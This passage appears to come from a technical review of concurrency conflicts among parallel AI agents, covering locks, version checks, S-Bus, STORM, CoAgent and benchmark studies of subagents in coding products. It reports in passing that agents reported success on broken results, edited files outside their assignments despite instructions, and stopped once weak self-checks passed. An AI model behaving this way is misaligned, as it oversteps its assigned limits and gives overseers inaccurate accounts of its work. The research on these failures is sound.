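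Both faults are *race conditions*, meaning that they depend on the order of the agents' reads and writes. *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) defines a *structural race condition* more narrowly. It occurs when two agents read the same version of an item and both save changes based on it, but the second doesn't reread the item after the first has saved. Software can detect this using only the record of reads and writes, not the content.

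### Why slow reasoning makes conflicts likely

A database usually finishes reading and writing within milliseconds. An agent runs a model between reading a file and writing to it. This takes seconds or minutes, during which other agents can change the file several times. The old text also stays in the agent's context window, so the agent keeps relying on it until something prompts it to read the file again.

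Suppose other agents change a file at random times, once every ten minutes on average. The probability that it changes within t minutes of being read is

1 − e^(−t/10)

Suppose a file changes at random, once every ten minutes on average. The chance that it changes between a program's read and its write is about 1 in 60,000 if the program takes 10 milliseconds, but 39% for an agent that takes five minutes. If the agent relies on five such files that change independently, the chance that at least one changes is 92%. Most of these changes won't affect the agent's work, but comparing file versions alone doesn't show which ones will.

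### A test for whether two tasks conflict

UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, applies a standard test from concurrent programming to agents. Let R be everything a task reads and W everything it writes. Tasks A and B conflict if

W_A ∩ (R_B ∪ W_B) ≠ ∅  or  W_B ∩ (R_A ∪ W_A) ≠ ∅

Two tasks conflict if either changes anything the other reads or changes. The stale read above is a conflict because B writes `utils.py` and A reads it. Two tasks that only read cannot conflict.

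The test is fairly easy to apply to several tool calls in one reply. Three web searches can safely run together, but a call that edits a configuration file conflicts with one that restarts the server using that file. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, the calls in one reply have no set order, and the developer decides whether to run them together or one at a time. OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, runs them one at a time by default, and its documentation warns of race conditions between tools that share state.

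Subagents are harder to test because nobody knows in advance everything they will read and write. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a change to Django, the web framework. One agent removed an outdated option from a core component, and three others then updated the code that used it. Each of the three had its own part of the program, so the plan treated their writes as separate. But two of them edited the same test file, and one agent's test set-up replaced the other's. One agent's code also relied on a stored value that the first agent had deleted. Every agent reported success. The missing value was found only in the final tests, and the lost test set-up might never have been noticed, because the remaining tests still passed.

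Mraz and colleagues ran the Django job with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Running the three updates in parallel took about 40% less time than running everything in sequence, but caused errors. They gave the failed plan back to the planning model, which identified the missing dependencies. The revised plan succeeded, was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one, and used about the same number of tokens.

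Even complete lists of what each subagent reads and writes won't reveal a conflict over an unstated assumption. Suppose one subagent writes code that stores prices in cents, and another writes code that displays prices in dollars. Each works only in its own file, so their lists don't overlap, but the shop displays a $19.99 item at $1,999. Both tasks depend on a rule about units, which the lists omit because it isn't written in any file.

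### Assigned ownership

The simplest remedy is to give each agent its own files to change. UT Austin's slides suggest having agents claim a task by creating a folder named after it. The operating system lets only one agent create that folder, so a second agent that tries has to pick another task.

This adds almost no overhead while the agents are working, but the orchestrator has to know beforehand which files each task will need. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, estimated how often tasks overlapped in their system, STORM. With four agents, 91.4% of the tasks covered a single file, yet half showed signs of depending on other tasks, and 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another agent's files. With eight agents, the overlap rose to 35.1%. They also found that agents often broke an instruction to stay within their own files.

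Ownership also controls only what agents write, but stale reads can be just as harmful. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) records an example on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines running many services. Three services, including one called geo, were running a faulty version of their software. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to create a *canary* of geo, a trial copy that would later receive a small share of real traffic.

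1. A lists the services and finds the three faulty ones.
2. B reads which version geo is running, which is still the faulty one.
3. B creates the canary with that version.
4. A repairs the three services on its list, which doesn't include the canary.

Both agents reported success, but they left a canary running the faulty version in the cluster. A had changed only existing services and B had only created a new one, so neither had modified the other's services. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have prevented the problem. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the repaired version, and if B had finished first, A would have found the canary and repaired it too.

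### Locks

A *lock* reserves an item until the agent holding the lock has finished. Several agents can usually share a lock for reading, but a lock for writing excludes all other agents. If agents lock everything they read or write and hold the locks until they finish, no agent can change what another is relying on.

Locks make agents wait for each other, which is much worse when agents think for minutes. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, used locks to stop agents from claiming the same task, and found that twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. The agents also failed to release locks, or updated the shared file without taking one. Cursor later reported that more prompting didn't help.

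A harness that manages the locks itself can prevent agents from forgetting them, but two agents can still each wait for something the other has locked. This is a *deadlock*, and the harness has to stop one agent to end it. Lyu and colleagues tested automatic locks on ten pairs of tasks they had designed to clash. Trials averaged 0.81 deadlocks, mainly because the agents read many things at the start and then tried to change some of them. On average, the two agents finished only 4% faster than if they had taken turns.

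### Separate working copies

Developers can also give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the copies at the end. Coding agents often do this with a *git worktree*, an extra working folder for the same project. The agents can't interfere with each other's files while they work, but none of them sees the others' changes until the merge. By then, they may have built a lot on incompatible choices.

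Git reports a conflict when two agents have changed the same lines. It would merge the renamed `func_A` and the call to `f_A` without reporting a conflict, because they are in different files. Running tests after the merge can catch this kind of error if they cover that code.

The evidence on worktrees is mixed. Yang and colleagues cite results for CAID, a system that gives agents separate worktrees and checks their work at the merge. CAID scored 63.3%, compared with 57.2% for a single agent and 55.5% for agents sharing one unprotected folder. Liu and colleagues tested the same approach with three models on a different set of programming tasks, and all three had lower average scores with worktrees than with a single agent.

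This remedy isn't available for many live systems. A developer can copy a program's source code, but there is only one production cluster, and an agent debugging it has to make real changes to see their effects. The same is true of a payment service or a customer's mailbox.

### Version checks before writing

Instead of locking an item, the harness can let agents work freely and check for changes when they try to save. Each item has a version number that goes up with every change. If the number for an item the agent relied on has gone up since the agent read it, the harness rejects the write, and the agent has to read the item again and retry. Database engineers call this *optimistic concurrency control*.

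With version checks, agents don't wait for each other, but an agent whose changes are rejected may lose minutes of work. On Lyu and colleagues' ten pairs of tasks, a version of this method that discarded all of an agent's work after a conflict restarted agents an average of 0.95 times per trial. It was slower than letting the agents take turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Cursor found version checks simpler and more robust than locks, though the agents still had trouble dividing the work.

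A basic version check also blocks many writes that would have been safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen operations on computer infrastructure, such as putting a new snapshot of data into use. Between the agent's read and its write, another program made either a harmless change, such as adding an audit note, or a change that made the action unsafe, such as marking the snapshot invalid.

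| What the database checks as it writes | Harmless changes that block the write | Unsafe writes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 45.5% of trials |
| Whether anything at all has changed | 100% | 0 |
| Whether this record's version has changed | 80% | 0 |
| Whether the action is still safe | 0% | 0 |

Checking the safety condition directly requires developers to list every condition in advance. When Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that weren't on the list, all five got through. The check and the write also have to be a single operation. When the software checked first and wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of trials again ended in an unsafe write, because the other program made its change between the two steps.

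The harness should also keep the version number itself. When the check used the number the model had copied into its request, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write. Most of these came from one small model, Phi-4-mini, which gave the wrong number in 43.7% of its requests. Sometimes that wrong number happened to match the new version number.

### Compensating actions

On a live system, the remaining option is to let a change take effect and undo it later if necessary. The step that undoes it, called a *compensating action*, has to be prepared before anything goes wrong. In Lyu and colleagues' framework, for instance, a tool that deletes a database first saves a copy of its contents.

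To undo agents' changes, developers have to build an inverse for every tool, and other people or programs may act on a change before anyone reverses it. If an agent releases a faulty update, restoring the old version doesn't fix customer orders that have already failed. Retrying an action can also cause errors. Setting a value to 5 twice is harmless, but adding the same order twice creates two orders.

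Some actions can't be fully undone. An agent can't unsend an email, and refunding a payment doesn't restore the situation that existed before it. Lyu and colleagues' framework therefore delays such actions until no other agent can invalidate the reason for them.

### S-Bus: reconstructing what each agent read

A version check needs a list of what the agent has read, and agents can't be relied on to keep one. Khan's S-Bus sits between the agents and the items they share, and builds the list by recording the version of each item an agent requests. When the agent saves its work, S-Bus compares those versions with the current ones and rejects the save if any have changed.

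Khan tested this with four GPT-4o-mini agents that each designed one part of a data system while reading the other parts. With the check off, 590 of 639 saves (92%) relied on an outdated version, compared with none of 638 with the check on. The zero is unsurprising, because S-Bus rejects exactly the saves that the test counts. The agents also had to retry often, with about 15 rejections for every 16 successful saves.

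It's much less clear that the check improved the work. In another experiment, where each agent owned one part of a programming task, a model acting as judge rated all 300 results coherent with the check on and all 300 with it off. The stale reads may have been harmless, or the judge may have been too lenient. Khan hadn't compared its coherence ratings with human ones.

When four agents wrote to a single shared item, the check seemed to increase contradictions. The judge found them in all 90 results with the check on and in 77 of 90 with it off. With the check on, agents retried until several contradictory contributions were in the same document, whereas with it off they overwrote one another, so fewer contributions survived.

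Repeated conflicts can also keep an agent from saving at all. If a proportion c of attempts conflict, and attempts are independent, the chance of saving within K attempts is

1 − c^K

With 16 agents writing to one item, 85.6% of write attempts failed. S-Bus allows five attempts per write by default, which gives each write a 54% chance of succeeding. The paper gives 47%, which doesn't match its own formula. A 95% chance would take about 20 attempts.

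The list of reads is also incomplete, because agents often use something they remember without requesting it again. Only 26.1% of the items they used in a given step were requested in that step. A record of reads from the whole session covered 99.8% of the items that agents said they had used, but agents overstated what they had used, and Khan puts the true coverage below 70%.

Khan also ran the same check through two ordinary databases, PostgreSQL and Redis. Across the three systems, none of 427,308 conflicts led to corrupted data. Existing databases can block these conflicts just as well if they receive a record of what each agent has read.

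### STORM: rejecting writes based on old files

Liu and colleagues built STORM for coding agents that share one folder. A manager agent divides the work among several engineers, and STORM accepts an engineer's write only if

v_read(g) = v_current(g) for every file g that the engineer has read.

If the system rejects an engineer's write, it returns the current file, the changes since that engineer last read it, and a list of other files that are out of date. It also reserves the file for that engineer for a short time, so that two engineers don't keep invalidating each other's work. Each engineer has to put a one-line comment above every edit, giving its name and the purpose of the code.

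In the main benchmark, Commit0-Lite, agents have to rewrite the code removed from 16 Python libraries. The first figure in each cell below is the percentage of all tests passed, which depends mostly on the largest libraries. The second is the average of the libraries' individual percentages.

| Model | One agent | Four agents in worktrees | Four agents with STORM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.7 / 66.4 | 24.6 / 63.8 | 46.2 / 82.5 |
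| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 34.0 / 75.3 | 16.7 / 57.4 | 61.4 / 70.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.8 / 65.2 | 18.5 / 44.0 | 32.3 / 63.2 |

STORM beat worktrees on both measures with every model. Its advantage over a single agent is less consistent, because two of the three models had a lower average per library with STORM. The single agent also had a much smaller budget. With Sonnet, it cost $66 for all 16 libraries, compared with $212 for worktrees and $292 for STORM. On PaperBench, where agents write the code for published research papers, STORM's lead over worktrees with Sonnet was only 1.4 points.

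The comments may matter more than the version checks. When Liu and colleagues removed the comments but kept the checks, Sonnet's scores fell from 46.2 to 26.6 on the first measure and from 82.5 to 70.9 on the second, only 2 and 7 points above worktrees. Most of the gain seems to have come from agents stating what their code was for, though the exact split is uncertain because results on individual libraries vary a lot.

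Planning also contributed. On the jinja library, the engineers in worktrees discovered only at the merge that their parts depended on each other. In the STORM run, the manager noticed the dependencies in advance, gave two closely connected files to one engineer and scheduled the dependent work around them. That group of tasks had no rejections.

STORM can't block a change an agent makes through a shell command, and it rejects edits to different functions in the same file even when they don't interact. In nearly all the failed runs, STORM had accepted edits outside an engineer's assigned files and edits by several engineers to the same file. Each edit was based on the current version of the file, but the code still didn't work together.

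### CoAgent: notifying agents instead of stopping them

Lyu and colleagues' CoAgent relies on an agent's ability to judge whether a change to a file matters and repair only the affected part of its work, which a database transaction can't do. In the canary example, the agent only had to change the canary's version after A repaired geo, rather than start again.

Notifying agents of each other's changes isn't enough, though. Suppose x and y both start at 8, one agent has to set x to half of y, and the other has to set y to half of x. Both write 4. Each then learns that the other's number has changed, so both write 2, then 1, and they never stop.

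CoAgent's protocol, MTPO (Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order), avoids this by ranking the agents before they start. The final result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order. In the example, the first agent sets x to 4 and ignores later changes to y. The second may initially set y to 4, but it corrects y to 2 after it is notified about x, and both agents are then finished.

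MTPO has three main rules:

- **Reads:** an agent sees changes by agents ranked before it, but not by those ranked after it.
- **Writes:** a change takes effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent changes an item after a later-ranked one has done so, the framework undoes the later-ranked change, applies the other and then restores the correct order. It can skip this if the later-ranked change would have replaced the whole value anyway.
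- **Notifications:** if an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the framework tells the later-ranked agent, which decides what to repair.

An action without an inverse, such as sending an email, has to wait until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

In the canary example, A ranked first. B learned of A's repair, reread geo's version, and corrected the canary with one command 6.4 seconds after A's change. The table compares this run with the alternatives.

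| Method | Time in seconds | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 | Yes |
| Both at once, no coordination | 31.8 | No |
| Locks | 53.1 | Yes |
| Version check, restart on conflict | 63.7 | Yes |
| MTPO | 32.8 | Yes |

Across all ten pairs of tasks, uncoordinated agents got the right result in 13% of trials. Compared with taking turns, MTPO's success rate was within about 5 percentage points, and it was 1.4 times as fast but used 1.15 times as many tokens. In 5 of the 100 MTPO trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered. The trials used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model, so a stronger one might do better.

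The results are impressive, but every trial had only two agents, and we can't infer anything about ordinary work from the 13% because the researchers chose tasks that would clash. The protocol also requires every tool to declare what it reads and writes, which rules out a general-purpose shell. CoAgent uses a second agent to build suitable tools as needed.

The guarantee also fits many subagents poorly. Lyu and colleagues define it for independent agents, not for subagents of one orchestrator, and assume that the tasks would succeed in any order. If two subagents have to build parts that fit together and their instructions don't say how, the result may be wrong whatever order they work in. Lyu and colleagues classify this as a specification failure, which their protocol isn't designed to solve.

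### Concurrency control or better specifications?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures blamed on poor communication between agents are really concurrency problems, and that developers should prioritize controlling them. They limit this claim to cases where agents share state that can change while one of them is reasoning.

The mechanism Yang and colleagues describe is convincing, but their estimate of its importance is less so. They cite an audit in which "inter-agent misalignment" accounted for 36.9% of failures, and attribute this to stale reads and inconsistent state. But an agent can also ignore or misunderstand another's message when no shared file or system has changed. Khan cites the same audit but says that consistency errors caused 23–31% of failures in one framework. Yang and colleagues also cite a coding system that solved 22% of its tasks with a graph showing which jobs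 had to wait for others, and 10% without it. Such a graph prevents conflicts, but it also specifies the work more completely, so preventing conflicts may not explain all of the improvement.

Chacón Sartori draws the opposite lesson from the Specification Gap experiment and recommends improving an incomplete brief instead of adding conflict detection. The pairs of agents in that experiment made incompatible guesses but shared no files while they worked, so lost updates and stale reads were impossible and locks wouldn't have helped. The program that looked for structural conflicts flagged only 62.9% of the failures, and its reports didn't help the merging agent.

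Running the same job in sequence and in parallel is a better way to separate the two causes. Mraz and colleagues did this with four coding jobs. The Django job succeeded when its tasks ran in sequence but failed when they ran in parallel, so the problem was concurrency. On two others, the planning models had too little information about the fault and wrote defective plans, which failed even in sequence. The fourth job came with detailed instructions that already included the important dependencies. Its agents recovered from their errors even without coordination and finished up to 2.4 times as fast.

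Four tasks are far too few to show which cause is more common, but they suggest that a good specification reduces the need for concurrency control, and that concurrency control does little to make up for a bad specification. When briefs are vague, I think Chacón Sartori's advice is the better place to start, though it has limits on live systems. Both briefs in the canary example were clear, and B still could not have learned from a description of its own task alone that A was about to change geo.

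### Conflicts that no lock can detect

Locks, version checks and MTPO all depend on knowing which items each agent reads and writes. The subagents that disagree about cents and dollars never read or write the same item, so none of these methods can detect the disagreement.

Version checks also miss a misreading that every agent shares. In the earlier example of ten subagents that all take "clear" to mean "delete", every check would pass. The result would be the same if they worked one at a time, so even a perfect guarantee that parallel work matches sequential work wouldn't help. Contradictory text can also pass, as it did in S-Bus when four agents added to one document in a valid order.

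An orchestrator can make some of these conflicts detectable by writing down the assumptions behind them, though only those it has noticed. If a shared file states that prices are in cents and both subagents read it before starting, neither has to guess. If someone later changes the file to dollars, a version check can reject work based on the old rule. UT Austin's slides similarly treat a task as ready for parallel work when its parts have fixed interfaces and separate tests.

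## What do current coding agents gain and lose by working in parallel?

Li and colleagues took a random sample of 354 tasks from existing coding benchmarks, whereas many experiments on conflicts between agents use tasks that researchers built or picked to cause conflicts. They gave each task to Codex (running GPT-5.4), Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) and Kimi Code (Kimi K3), once with subagents switched on and once with them switched off. The 2,124 runs cost $20,780 at list prices.

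SWE-bench Verified has the shortest tasks, in which the agent fixes a single issue. In RepoZero, the agent translates existing code into another language, and in NL2Repo it builds a Python library from a written specification. In ProgramBench, the agent rebuilds a command-line program from its documentation and a copy it can run. LoopsBench has the longest tasks, in which the agent makes a series of changes that depend on each other. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each product fully solved, first with subagents and then without.

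| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 59.0 / 83.0 | 59.0 / 77.0 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.7 / 40.0 | 26.7 / 42.7 | 38.7 / 37.3 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 57.7 / 34.6 | 65.4 / 57.7 | 46.2 / 57.7 |
| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 25.0 / 21.4 | 21.4 / 7.1 | 25.0 / 25.0 |

On the short SWE-bench tasks, subagents lowered Claude Code's success rate by 24.0 percentage points and Kimi Code's by 18.0. On LoopsBench, they raised Claude Code's by 14.3 points. The largest gain was Codex's 23.1 points on NL2Repo, where Kimi Code got worse. Over all 354 tasks, Codex solved 8 more with subagents, while Claude Code solved 42 fewer and Kimi Code 19 fewer. Only the two losses were statistically significant.

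The share of tests passed gives partial credit for unfinished programs. Averaged over the three products, subagents lowered this share by 8.3 points on RepoZero, made almost no difference on NL2Repo, and raised it by 1.2 points on ProgramBench and 4.3 on LoopsBench. Nearly all of the RepoZero loss came from Claude Code, whose share fell by 23.4 points. The benchmarks require increasingly large programs in the order listed here, so Li and colleagues suggest that subagents help more on larger programs. This seems plausible, but it rests on only four benchmarks, which also differ in other ways.

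The extra tokens brought little benefit. Codex had the largest increase. Including failed runs, it used 24.1 million tokens per solved task with subagents and 7.7 million without them.

Parallel work also usually took longer. Average running time rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. In 366 cases, a product solved the same task with and without subagents, and subagents saved at least 20% of the time in only 46 of them. One reason is that subagents often overlapped for only a small part of the run. In the median run, Kimi Code had two or more subagents active for 15.6% of the time and Codex for 23.9%. In about a quarter of its runs, Codex started subagents but never had two active at once. Claude Code overlapped its subagents for 52.7% of the median run and was still slower, probably because it kept adding rounds of investigation and review.

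### Single runs and time limits

Codex solved 71 SWE-bench tasks with subagents and 71 without, including nine in each setting that it didn't solve in the other. Li and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that subagents let a product solve tasks it otherwise couldn't. But each setting was run only once, and an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so two runs without subagents might have differed just as much.

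The same problem affects Claude Code's gain on LoopsBench, where it solved six tasks with subagents and two without. If subagents made no difference, four changed results would still all go the same way one time in eight. The evidence for Claude Code's loss on SWE-bench is much stronger, since it solved 29 tasks only without subagents and 5 only with them.

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured how much results vary between runs. (This is not the Lyu group that built CoAgent.) They ran Codex with newer models on 30 random tasks from NL2Repo and 30 from ProgramBench. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same setup on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. When they repeated the comparison, the effect of subagents switched between a gain and a loss on 10 of the 30 tasks. One pair of runs therefore provides almost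 no evidence about a single task, though averages over many tasks are more reliable.

Time limits also shaped Li and colleagues' results on ProgramBench. Claude Code and Kimi Code ran for about 39 to 40 minutes on average and passed less than 2% of the tests, with or without subagents. The seqtk task had a 40-minute limit, so the limit presumably cut off most of their runs. Their results therefore mostly show whether they could get anything working in that time. Codex usually finished sooner, and passed 58.3% of the tests with subagents and 53.5% without.

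Lyu, Yin and Zhang allowed four hours and let each agent decide when it had finished. They measured the share of hidden tests that each program passed.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
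| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains from subagents are small but consistent. More than half of the 4.7-point gain with GPT-6.1 Sol came from one task, on which a single agent scored 13.0% and the version with subagents scored 87.7%. At equal cost, a single agent matched or beat the version with subagents. A version that used the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna for the subagents scored about 2 points below a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent on both benchmarks and still cost more.

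Lyu, Yin and Zhang mainly tested Codex, which had lost little even under the shorter limits, so their results don't show that a longer limit turns the large losses in Claude Code and Kimi Code into gains. They did see similar patterns in a smaller test of Claude Code with Opus 5.5.

### What the seqtk run lost by waiting

In the seqtk run described earlier, Kimi Code's orchestrator divided the work sensibly but then waited for its whole batch of subagents until it reached the 40-minute limit. The first two finished after 22.3 and 26.7 minutes, which left it more than 13 minutes to test the finished pieces and notice that others were missing. One of the missing pieces was `seq`, which transforms sequences, so the official test of that command returned "unrecognized command".

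In the seqtk run, the program passed only 92 of 440 tests (21%), but this was one of Kimi Code's better results on ProgramBench. With subagents, Kimi Code averaged 1.7% over 50 tasks, and the seqtk run accounted for about a quarter of that average.

### 804 faults in 650 runs

Li and colleagues also examined how coordination broke down. Three annotators divided up the records of all 1,062 runs with subagents and compared each with the matching run without them. Two annotators labelled each run independently. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

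The study found 804 instances of 28 failure patterns across 650 runs. The patterns fall into four groups: problems with shared files and merging (33.2% of instances), managing subagents after launch (29.0%), dividing the work (28.5%), and passing on context (9.3%). The table gives some of the main types, each with a case from the study.

| Type of failure | Share of instances | Example |
|---|---|---|
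| Concurrent writes | 26.5% | A Codex subagent replaced files that the orchestrator had already written and built |
| Fan-out exhausted the budget | 19.2% | Claude Code kept starting investigators and critics until the deadline and left a program that couldn't build |
| Subagents ended early | 15.9% | The deadline stopped 18 subagents in the seqtk run |
| Agents disturbed a shared environment | 6.7% | Two Claude Code subagents kept their test data in the same temporary folder, and one replaced the other's |
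| Nobody took over failed work | 5.2% | A rate limit stopped a Claude Code subagent that was looking for errors, and the orchestrator neither restarted it nor did the checks |
| Incomplete brief | 2.9% | A Kimi Code brief left out a requirement to export a package's metadata |
| Required work had no owner | 2.0% | Kimi Code assigned five parts of a library but not its core module |
| No agreed interface | 0.6% | One Kimi Code subagent returned file permissions as a number, while another wrote tests that expected text such as "755" |

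The products failed in different ways. Concurrent writes made up 62.9% of the failure instances in Codex, where the orchestrator can keep writing code while its subagents work. In Claude Code, 39.8% came from an unbalanced workload, mostly because it launched too many subagents. Exhausted budgets and early endings together made up 35% of all instances, and both depend on the deadline. With more time, some of these runs would have been slow and expensive instead of incomplete.

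### Why so few failures look like bad briefs

Incomplete briefs, missing interface agreements and work without an owner together make up only 5.5% of instances, but I don't think this classification is enough to conclude that vague instructions are a minor problem for these products.

A label records what went wrong, which may not be the original cause. Two agents may overwrite the same file because neither brief said who owned it. In the Codex example in the table, the orchestrator and its subagent each built a version of the same program in the same folder, with different layouts. Naming one owner for those files would probably have prevented the clash. If every concurrent write resulted from unstated ownership, the share linked to missing instructions would rise from 5.5% to 32%. That is surely too high, because agents also break clear instructions, as the engineers in STORM often did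 when they edited files outside their assignment. Li and colleagues' counts can't show where the true share lies between those two figures.

None of the 28 patterns covers a subagent that misreads an unclear brief, which is the failure that matters most for vague instructions. If the subagent's work fits with the other agents' work but does the wrong thing, the run fails some tests and the annotators have no coordination fault to label.

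The tasks were also unusually clear. NL2Repo provides a written specification, and ProgramBench provides a working program that a subagent can run whenever it is unsure what the output should look like. Most of the vagueness must therefore have come from the orchestrator's briefs. A user who asks a coding agent to "clean up the project" gives it no such specification or program to check its work against.

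The shares measure how often each fault occurred, not how much harm it did. The program with the overwritten files passed its official test after the orchestrator repaired it, and the package with the incomplete brief passed all its tests. The library passed none of its tests because nobody owned its core module, even though work without an owner accounts for only 2.0% of fault instances.

### An earlier audit of fixed teams

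*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known earlier audit of this kind. The 36.9% figure for "inter-agent misalignment" that Yang and colleagues attribute to concurrency problems comes from an earlier version of the paper. The latest version covers 1,642 runs in seven frameworks and sorts their failures into 14 types.

Those frameworks mostly used fixed workflows and older models. ChatDev, for example, imitates a software company by giving agents set roles, such as programmer and tester, and having them take turns. Agents that take turns have little chance to overwrite each other's work at the same moment, which probably explains why concurrent writes feature heavily in Li and colleagues' list but not in this one.

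Cemri and colleagues include a category that Li and colleagues lack, in which an agent goes ahead on a wrong assumption instead of asking for clarification. It accounted for 6.8% of failures and is closer to the problem of vague instructions than anything in Li and colleagues' newer classification. The 6.8% can't be compared directly with the 2.9% for incomplete briefs, because the 6.8% covers what the receiving agent did and the 2.9% covers what the sending agent left out. Two changes to ChatDev's design raised its success by 9.4% and 15.6%, so at least some of its failures came from how the developers had organised the agents.

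### When parallel work helped

To find out what makes subagents useful, Li and colleagues looked at 131 pairs of runs in which the version with subagents did better. This meant that it passed more tests, solved a task the other version didn't, or finished at least 20% and at least one minute sooner without passing fewer tests. Three conditions recurred across these pairs.

- **The parts complemented each other.** In rebuilding jusText, a text-extraction library, Kimi Code's orchestrator wrote the core algorithm while eight subagents handled the surrounding files and checks. The job took 468 seconds instead of 734, and both versions passed every test.
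- **Agents tried alternatives, and the orchestrator chose between them.** Codex's orchestrator and a subagent each rebuilt the environment for a game called Halite. The orchestrator combined the better parts of both, and the result passed 292 of 391 tests. Without subagents, the program didn't build.
- **A subagent checked the work independently.** On a set of security exercises, a Codex subagent found a mathematical requirement that the orchestrator then used to correct its solution. The version without subagents failed.

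These pairs show how subagents can help, but not how often they will. Li and colleagues chose them because they had gone well and didn't report how often the same conditions were present in runs that went badly. In the Halite case, the single agent might also have produced a working program on a second attempt.

In one of the cases where agents tried alternatives, the job was to rebuild a library called unidecode. One subagent followed version 1.3.8 and another followed version 1.4.0. The orchestrator compared the results and chose 1.4.0, which passed more tests than the run without subagents. Because both subagents had done the same job, comparing their results showed that the instructions had left open which version to follow.

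Lyu and colleagues suggest that some of the gains arise because a single agent often stops too early. On 16 hard ProgramBench tasks, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed, even when the checks were poor. While rebuilding a database tool, for example, it never connected its tests to a database. Using subagents raised the average score on these tasks by 8.8 points. Telling a single agent, in one extra sentence, to explore the working copy thoroughly before writing code raised it by 6.7 points.

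The sentence added 50% to the cost, while subagents added 275%. However, its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents, so it helped a lot on a few tasks and little on most. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before stopping, the average gain from subagents shrank to 2.8 points and the sentence no longer helped.

Subagents also benefit from starting with an empty conversation. In much longer runs, single agents tended to keep reworking the same code. When one GPT-6.1 Sol agent resumed its conversation about a program for viewing differences between files, it spent an hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes. New sessions given the same code checked it more broadly and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour. A single agent can also get this benefit by restarting.

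How the work divides also affects speed. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately. After five minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 47.2% of them with subagents, compared with 16.9% as a single agent. With subagents, it also finished in 19 minutes on average instead of 27. On ProgramBench, no test can pass until one file connects the modules into a working program. The orchestrator wrote that file after a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 9.0 for a single agent, so the subagents gave no early lead.

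Work that divides cleanly can support far more agents. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how 1,000 agents at Anthropic wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents had to prove 60 statements, and the proof checker, Lean, could verify each step, so a plausible but wrong proof could not pass as finished.

The set-up also avoided several of the faults in Li and colleagues' list. Each agent had its own isolated machine and Git branch, claimed tasks through a shared database, and was told to ask the lead agent if a task was unclear. In an earlier attempt with about 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Anthropic didn't run a single agent for comparison, and the agents started with 47 lemmas from an earlier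 proof, so the result shows that this many agents can work in parallel but not how much doing so helped. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other like tools with well-defined inputs and outputs, but struggle when they must deal with each other as peers.

### How well do models delegate?

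The benefits depend on how well the orchestrator divides the work and decides when not to divide it. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested how well orchestrators divide work in *SwarmBench* by forbidding them to do any of the work themselves and hiding part of each task from them. The test had 400 samples across eight types of task, such as finding the right files among near-duplicates and diagnosing a software failure from its logs. Every orchestrator chose its subagents from the same pool of models.

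GPT-5.4 did best, with an average score of 50.5 out of 100, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.5. GPT-5.4's scores ranged from 87.8 for downloading files to 10.0 for diagnosing failures. The benchmark can't show whether GPT-5.4 would have done better alone, because the only single agents Gao and colleagues tested were small models from the subagent pool, the best of which averaged 24.4.

A model acting as judge also rated how well the orchestrators split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. They were consistently weakest at combining the results, which makes it harder to catch misreadings at that stage.

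Running more subagents at once didn't reliably save more time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved more time with a moderate number. Giving GPT-5.4 notes from earlier runs raised its scores by 0.3 to 6.5 points on the four types of task Gao and colleagues tested. Removing the notes on each subagent model's strengths lowered scores the most.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *MS-Eval* whether models know when to delegate. They wrote an ideal delegation plan for each of 166 office and research tasks. Of these plans, 89 used subagents. The other 77 used none, because one agent was already efficient enough.

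| Model | Delegated when it shouldn't | Didn't delegate when it should | Overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 64.9% | 8.9% | 24.6% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 59.7% | 15.7% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57.1% | 16.8% | 20.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 16.8% | 50.5% | 17.9% |
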